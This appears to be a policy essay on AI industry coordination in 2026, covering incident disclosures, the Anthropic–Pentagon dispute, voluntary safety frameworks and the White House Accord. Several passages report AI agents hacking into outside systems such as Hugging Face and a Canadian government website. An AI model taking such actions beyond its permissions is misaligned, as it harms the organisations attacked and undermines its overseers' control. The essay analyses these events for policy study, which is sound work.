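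OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in September that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that by then OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some of the testing was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm. But the published cases are a small selection chosen by the companies.

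### Was openness rewarded?

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it costs D in bad publicity and legal trouble. If somebody else exposes it, the cost is C, which is higher because the developer now also looks dishonest. With q as the probability of exposure, disclosing is cheaper when

D < q × C

If being exposed does a developer three times as much damage as confessing, and it cares only about limiting that damage, it should confess when it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. OpenAI was almost certain to be exposed once Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, so its disclosure is weak evidence of candour. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, which suggests that exposure was unlikely, so its disclosure is better evidence of good faith.

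OpenAI's announcement gave other companies more reason to disclose their own incidents. OpenAI had already taken the worst of the publicity, the others could look better by comparison, and reporters now knew what to ask about. That would explain why the disclosures came close together. Anthropic may have had a further reason, since it was a few months from selling shares to the public and investors can sue over concealed risks.

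Disclosure brought few rewards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and an analyst there joked that Anthropic was boasting of three hacks to OpenAI's one. Anthropic's shares still went on sale in November at a valuation of about a trillion dollars, so the disclosure cannot have done much damage, but it is hard to show that it did any good. Meta published far less and received a letter from a senator. OpenAI eventually published a great deal, including an admission of missed warnings that Alabama's investigators can now read. A company's lawyers might well conclude that a short statement is safer.

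Disclosure helped other developers. Anthropic found its own incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it later built a test based on parts of the Hugging Face attack to see how its newer models would behave. It also released the full record of its worst incident so that others could study it. A company weighing D against q × C would leave out these benefits to rivals and the public.

### Observing, comparing and leaving

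Reputation can discipline a developer only if outsiders find out what it did, compare it with its competitors and take their business elsewhere. AI developers have nobody like the record-keeping judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, and most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies' own logs.

Outsiders detected some breaches but missed most of the others. Hugging Face caught its intruder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Transluce, a research group, found traces of AI agents trying and apparently failing to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It suspected OpenAI's agents but would not attribute the attempts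 with confidence (ABC News, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Outsiders can detect a breach when they are the victim, when they run the test, or when the agent leaves traces on a public website.

Comparing developers is even harder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That ranking may have been fair on the evidence available, since OpenAI ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers, but it was based on what companies do to look for danger. Incident counts would have been no better a basis, because a company that searches 481 million records will find more incidents than one that searches none, and would rank lower for being more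 careful.

Switching models is easy, but even a fully informed customer would have had trouble finding a safer alternative, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all had a model break into somebody else's systems. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, so other customers would have used any capacity freed by one who left. Most of the people harmed were not customers. Hugging Face, which had more cause to be angry than anyone, drew closer to OpenAI. Its chief executive found no malicious intent and praised the collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to models for defending its systems.

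The pressure on the developers came from state attorneys general, a senator and the Australian government, all of whom have powers that customers lack, and also from inside the companies. In the autumn, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to ABC News. Researchers see incidents long before the public does, and they are harder to replace than customers.

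## Employees, shared norms and the Pentagon dispute

A researcher who distrusts an AI developer can take a job with a competitor. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, the employer can do little to stop this because state law voids most non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival after they leave. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers to take code or documents, but they remember which training methods worked and how their old employer tested for danger. Britain gives employers more power to restrict such moves, and Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year. China limits the movement of its AI researchers, so job changes mostly connect American developers with one another.

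### Movement and pay

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of technology workers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Two years after joining, 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The ratios probably overstate Anthropic's advantage, because it was smaller than OpenAI and DeepMind and was hiring fast, so it had fewer people to lose and more jobs to fill.

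Those figures predate the bidding war that Meta began in June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg then personally recruited researchers. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a Meta executive replied that such sums were only for a few leadership posts. Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in a memo on 30 June, of whom seven came from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

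OpenAI responded by giving special bonuses to about a thousand employees. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei refused to match individual offers, arguing that nobody should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. At least two of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks.

### What staff take with them

People who change employers take safety practices with them. Anthropic's founders brought their concerns from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable systems, joined Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. Some researchers move to outside evaluators. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'*. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside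 companies could help sustain a pacing agreement, and an evaluator needs staff who know what to look for.

The same moves spread capability and make it more expensive for a developer to slow down alone. A researcher who owns $4 million of the employer's shares would forgo $1.2 million if the shares gained 20 per cent in a year of pacing instead of 50 per cent in a year of racing. A rival that keeps racing can offer the faster growth, so the slower employer has to make up the difference or risk losing the researcher. Making up the difference for 500 such people would cost $600 million a year. If all the developers slowed down together, they would not have to pay this, because none of them could offer faster growth.

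A reputation for caution offsets some of that expense, since some people will take less money to work somewhere they trust. But hiring them also speeds up the company's work. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. His move gave Anthropic another person to build more capable models.

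Staff can punish an employer when enough of them act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board gave in within five days. The employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending. The board they defeated was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. A single departure has much less force. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

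### Two limits and a deadline

Employees are partly responsible for limits on military use. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The norm then weakened as OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024 and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. That July the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

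By then American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for about a year. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

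In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the department would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without limits.

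Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

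### OpenAI's contract and the letters from rival staff

Late on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to run models on the department's classified networks. The contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it had kept the same limits as Anthropic and protected them better. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved, and the contract cited the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they then stood. OpenAI also said the department should offer these terms to every developer and should not label Anthropic a risk. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

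In a memo, Amodei told employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of its messaging about them was false. He apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked. Each side had a point. Anthropic's limits applied even to uses the law allowed, while OpenAI's depended largely on rules that the government itself writes and interprets. But OpenAI would be running the software, whereas Anthropic could not have known whether the department had broken its promise.

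As the deadline approached, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They argued that the department was relying on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while the companies did not know where the others stood. The signatories were trying to raise the probability that the other side cooperates, which is p in Askell and colleagues' rule. They had little time and could not sign or refuse a contract for their employers.

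Employee pressure continued after OpenAI's announcement. On 13 March, OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a Washington court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies supported Anthropic in a parallel case in California. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the contract. This pressure may have contributed to the stricter wording, though OpenAI also faced angry customers.

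### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
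| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with Anthropic asking for a rehearing |

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had demanded a say in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to phone for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

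In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

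The appeals court in Washington decided that the second law did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched the model again. That worry applies to every developer, since each trains its own model. Anthropic differed from the others because it had announced its limits and stuck to them, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson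 dissented partly for this reason. She wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

The department's side has a reasonable argument that does not depend on sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the armed forces cannot accept. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would also prefer elected officials to set the limits. But this is an argument for buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

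On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, but the California court's record of the negotiations shows only the two narrower limits still in dispute.

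### Did the norm hold?

Anthropic had little to gain by giving way, since the contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, about 2 per cent of its 2025 revenue. It told the California court that the full set of sanctions for holding out could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract. The condition that failed in Askell and colleagues' list was low exposure, under which a company that cooperates alone should not suffer too badly. The US government could enforce a norm among American developers, but here it penalised the company that kept one.

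Anthropic suffered less than it had feared. More than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. But the California court blocked the widest ban within a month, and Claude topped Apple's American app chart as people sided with Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government also still wanted its technology. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, in the spring. A smaller developer, or one whose models the government could easily replace, would have less reason to think it could survive a refusal.

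OpenAI felt it had to claim the same two limits in public and then tighten its wording, which suggests that staff and customers still cared about them. But no other large developer made them a condition of sale that overrode the government's reading of the law. Hegseth had told Amodei at their February meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's contract did not weaken his position.

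### The resignations of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human ability without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

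Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but expected everyone else to be reckless, so they believed they had to get there first. Hunters in a Stag Hunt fail to cooperate for the same reason. Coxon considered this fear of other developers excessive, at least within the United States. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he believed the Hugging Face breach had made pacing agreements between American developers more feasible, but he was much less hopeful about preventing a global race.

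Bilal Chughtai, who had recently left DeepMind's safety team, made his reasons public on 14 September. He thought that AI might kill everyone and that alignment research was falling further behind, and he called for coordination to end a "manic race", according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. DeepMind lost two safety researchers when he and Engels left, but neither gave up safety work. Engels moved to METR, and Chughtai planned to help more people work on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Anthropic, by contrast, lost someone who made its models more capable. If only the most worried people leave, the staff who remain may be less inclined to object next time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than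 10 per cent. Staff at several companies had also signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* without resigning.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

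Much of this was already under way before the resignations. Hassabis had proposed the body in July. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had also paused part of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The resignations probably made it harder for executives to stay quiet, but they did not persuade the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the day Coxon left, because "the Chinese won't pause". That week, the executives endorsed a slowdown by everyone, so none of them had to slow down until the others agreed.

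## Safety promises and the White House Accord of 2026

By the time the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a joint slowdown in September 2026, their companies had been making voluntary safety promises for more than three years. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first set at the White House in July 2023. They promised to test their models for dangers, both internally and with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Others joined over the next year, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*.

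Those promises carried no penalties, and President Biden, who had asked for them, soon left office. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a partly different group of 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise. Each would publish a framework explaining which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but by then the French hosts cared more about investment. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participants had to present company safety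 frameworks at hastily organised events in hotels around the city. The summit did not turn the earlier promises into requirements, though the columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, relayed the view that it should have.

### How a threshold works

In a frontier safety framework, a developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises to have certain protections in place once a model has it. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

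Above that line, Anthropic promises to run classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Trusted users, such as vetted biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, watches for attempts to misuse its models, and protects the model's weights (the trained parameters) against theft. It first turned on these protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the line.

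Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until October 2024 it specified its tests in advance. Fixed tests went out of date quickly, so it began requiring its staff to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

The policy has a second column for what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which differs from Anthropic's own commitments at the next threshold, when a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic would recommend that the industry have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing such a model. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of use, and to share what it learns about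 the threat with policymakers.

### If a rival is less careful

Between February 2025 and February 2026, all three leading American developers published versions of their frameworks that made some safeguards depend on what their rivals did. Google DeepMind was the first, with its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. The framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but it gave no procedure for deciding whether they had.

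OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at once.

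That clause may not last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking ability. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

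Anthropic moved furthest because it had promised the most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's September 2023 policy, which committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

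In the new policy Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. In place of the pause, it made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
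- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises therefore don't cover weaker models. They also don't cover the most likely kind of race, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning, including a comparison with its competitors. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that others pose anyway, its board and its Long-Term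 Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who help choose the board, must both approve. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline on the same day that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic kept its limits on military use that week but gave up the commitment that might have hurt it far more. Losing the military contract would do it little harm, while a developer that paused when its rivals did not could lose its place at the frontier.

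### What a condition does to a promise

In the earlier example, two developers get 3 each if both keep their safeguards and 1 each if both drop them. If only one drops them, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, and OpenAI believes it. OpenAI then gets 3 by keeping its own safeguards and 5 by dropping them. If Anthropic instead promises to keep its safeguards only as long as OpenAI does, and can respond immediately, OpenAI gets 3 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping them. Only the conditional promise gives OpenAI a reason to keep its safeguards.

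But two developers with such a clause can also both drop their safeguards, each because the other has. Both then get 1 without breaking their promises. A lot depends on what each assumes when it cannot tell how careful the other is, and the companies differ on this. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before it may relax its safeguards, so it keeps them when it is unsure. Anthropic's second promise applies only once it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so it is free to go ahead when it is unsure.

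Suppose five careful competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to prove to outsiders that they are careful. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so about two times out of three Anthropic's promise would not apply even though every competitor was behaving well. Better evidence would fix this, and Anthropic seems to know it, since it hopes that companies will "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety. The comparison with OpenAI is reversed for the weapons safeguards already in use, because Anthropic says it will keep those whatever its rivals do, while OpenAI's clause covers safeguards of that kind.

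Even under OpenAI's conditions, safeguards can weaken step by step. Suppose a careless newcomer creates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster, and each developer that relaxes its safeguards in response adds 0.2 points. Each can fairly argue that it adds little compared with the existing danger, but after five have relaxed, the chance has doubled to 2 per cent. Keeping one's safeguards stronger than the rival's does not prevent this, because each developer only has to be more careful than the least careful one.

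Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports Anthropic's argument. In the model, slowing alone reduces the danger only while a firm is ahead, which is the case Anthropic's first promise covers. The model also gives a reason to doubt that promise, because it ends when the lead does. A rival that hides its best model could end the lead without Anthropic knowing, or Anthropic could overestimate a rival's hidden model and stop waiting too soon.

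Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its word by revising the policy, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now think that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the revision lowered p, the probability that each developer assigns to the others' cooperation. But a company that keeps a promise on paper and would drop it the first time it hurt does not deserve a high p either, and the old policy had never been tested in that way.

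### Scoring the promises

Few people have checked systematically whether companies do what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide to compare what the 16 signatories had disclosed with the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

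Because the method counts only public evidence, a company that guards its weights well but says nothing publicly about it gets no credit, which probably explains some of those zeros. The method also favors companies that publish a lot. Still, a promise does little to reassure a rival if outsiders can't see whether it is being kept.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear point at which development would pause, so a company could follow its framework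 fully and never have to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, also gives credit for thorough procedures, which companies can have checked most easily. Anthropic, for instance, has outside reviewers check about once a year whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy, but they do not judge whether its models were safe.

### The White House Accord

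On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is mainly a supplier to the other five. The document takes up one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

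1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
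4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Antitrust law is central to a separate dispute over who will write common tests for them.

The Accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and no agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories left open whether Congress should later write the measures into law, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks, according to NDTV Profit (2026). On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking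 outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have helped.

Unlike the frameworks, the Accord has no clause about rivals. The companies committed to it whether or not anyone required them to. They could do so at little risk because the text sets no threshold for danger and no point at which a company must stop, so a company can meet all four layers while still racing its rivals.

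Even controls can be expensive, however. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. If that applied to all of its work, a rival with no monitoring could do six training runs with the compute OpenAI needs for five. The Accord sets no minimum level of monitoring, so the rival could use a much cheaper system and still claim to comply. The pressure to cut corners that Askell and colleagues describe therefore affects how good a company's controls are, rather than whether it has them.

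The external auditor could in principle solve part of this. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls it the Accord's most interesting feature, since banks and public companies already rely on independent testing. But the signatories did not settle who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results, and a company may choose and pay its own auditor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator inside a company helps sustain an agreement because rivals learn of a breach sooner. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the audited company's directors and not to its rivals.

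Smaller developers were already complaining about secrecy before the Accord. In early August the administration had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models, but it kept the rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

On 3 December, the administration met the signatories again, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

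The Accord splits a large bargain into small dated steps, as Oye recommended for states that could not enforce their agreements. In January, anyone will be able to see whether a company such as Meta has hired an auditor, and a company that was the only one to miss the date would look bad. The order of the steps is odd, though, unless the companies want the auditors to help write the minimum standards. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they will begin with little to audit against.

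### The Paris call

On 9 November, six weeks after the Accord, President Macron brought governments and companies together around a second text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six governments signed it: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list from the Canadian prime minister's office, which also includes ten companies and four civil-society groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on that list, though its prime minister took part in the meeting, as did the British prime minister and the US Treasury secretary.

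| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator, with no rule on who chooses it | Evaluation by qualified independent experts |
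| Published results | Not required | Non-sensitive results, in a shared public repository |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Penalties | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call, according to BetaKit. No Chinese developer signed either text, although Zhipu had signed in Seoul.

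The Paris signatories promised more that would be useful to one another. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers are to disclose their models' known abilities, limits and risks, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Developers and governments are to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including losses of control. Governments are also to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. If such warnings had existed in the spring of 2026, Anthropic might have searched its records before July.

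The promises are weaker because Google, one of the three companies with the strongest public models, has not signed. Smaller signatories such as Synthesia, which makes AI video, give up little by promising to disclose dangerous abilities that they are unlikely to have. Anthropic and OpenAI would publicly reveal how far ahead they are, while Google and Meta could read the repository without contributing to it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency gave no timetable and no sanctions. Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China and that Britain chairs in 2027.

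### From promise to duty

Parts of these promises are already law in some American states. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists the main laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of critical incidents. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, applies from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut protects employees who report risks. Audits under the Accord should therefore start about a year before Illinois requires any.

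GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the laws grew out of the voluntary frameworks. California holds a developer to the framework it publishes and can seek up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in September, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine is therefore unlikely to change much, but a public finding that a company had broken its own rules might.

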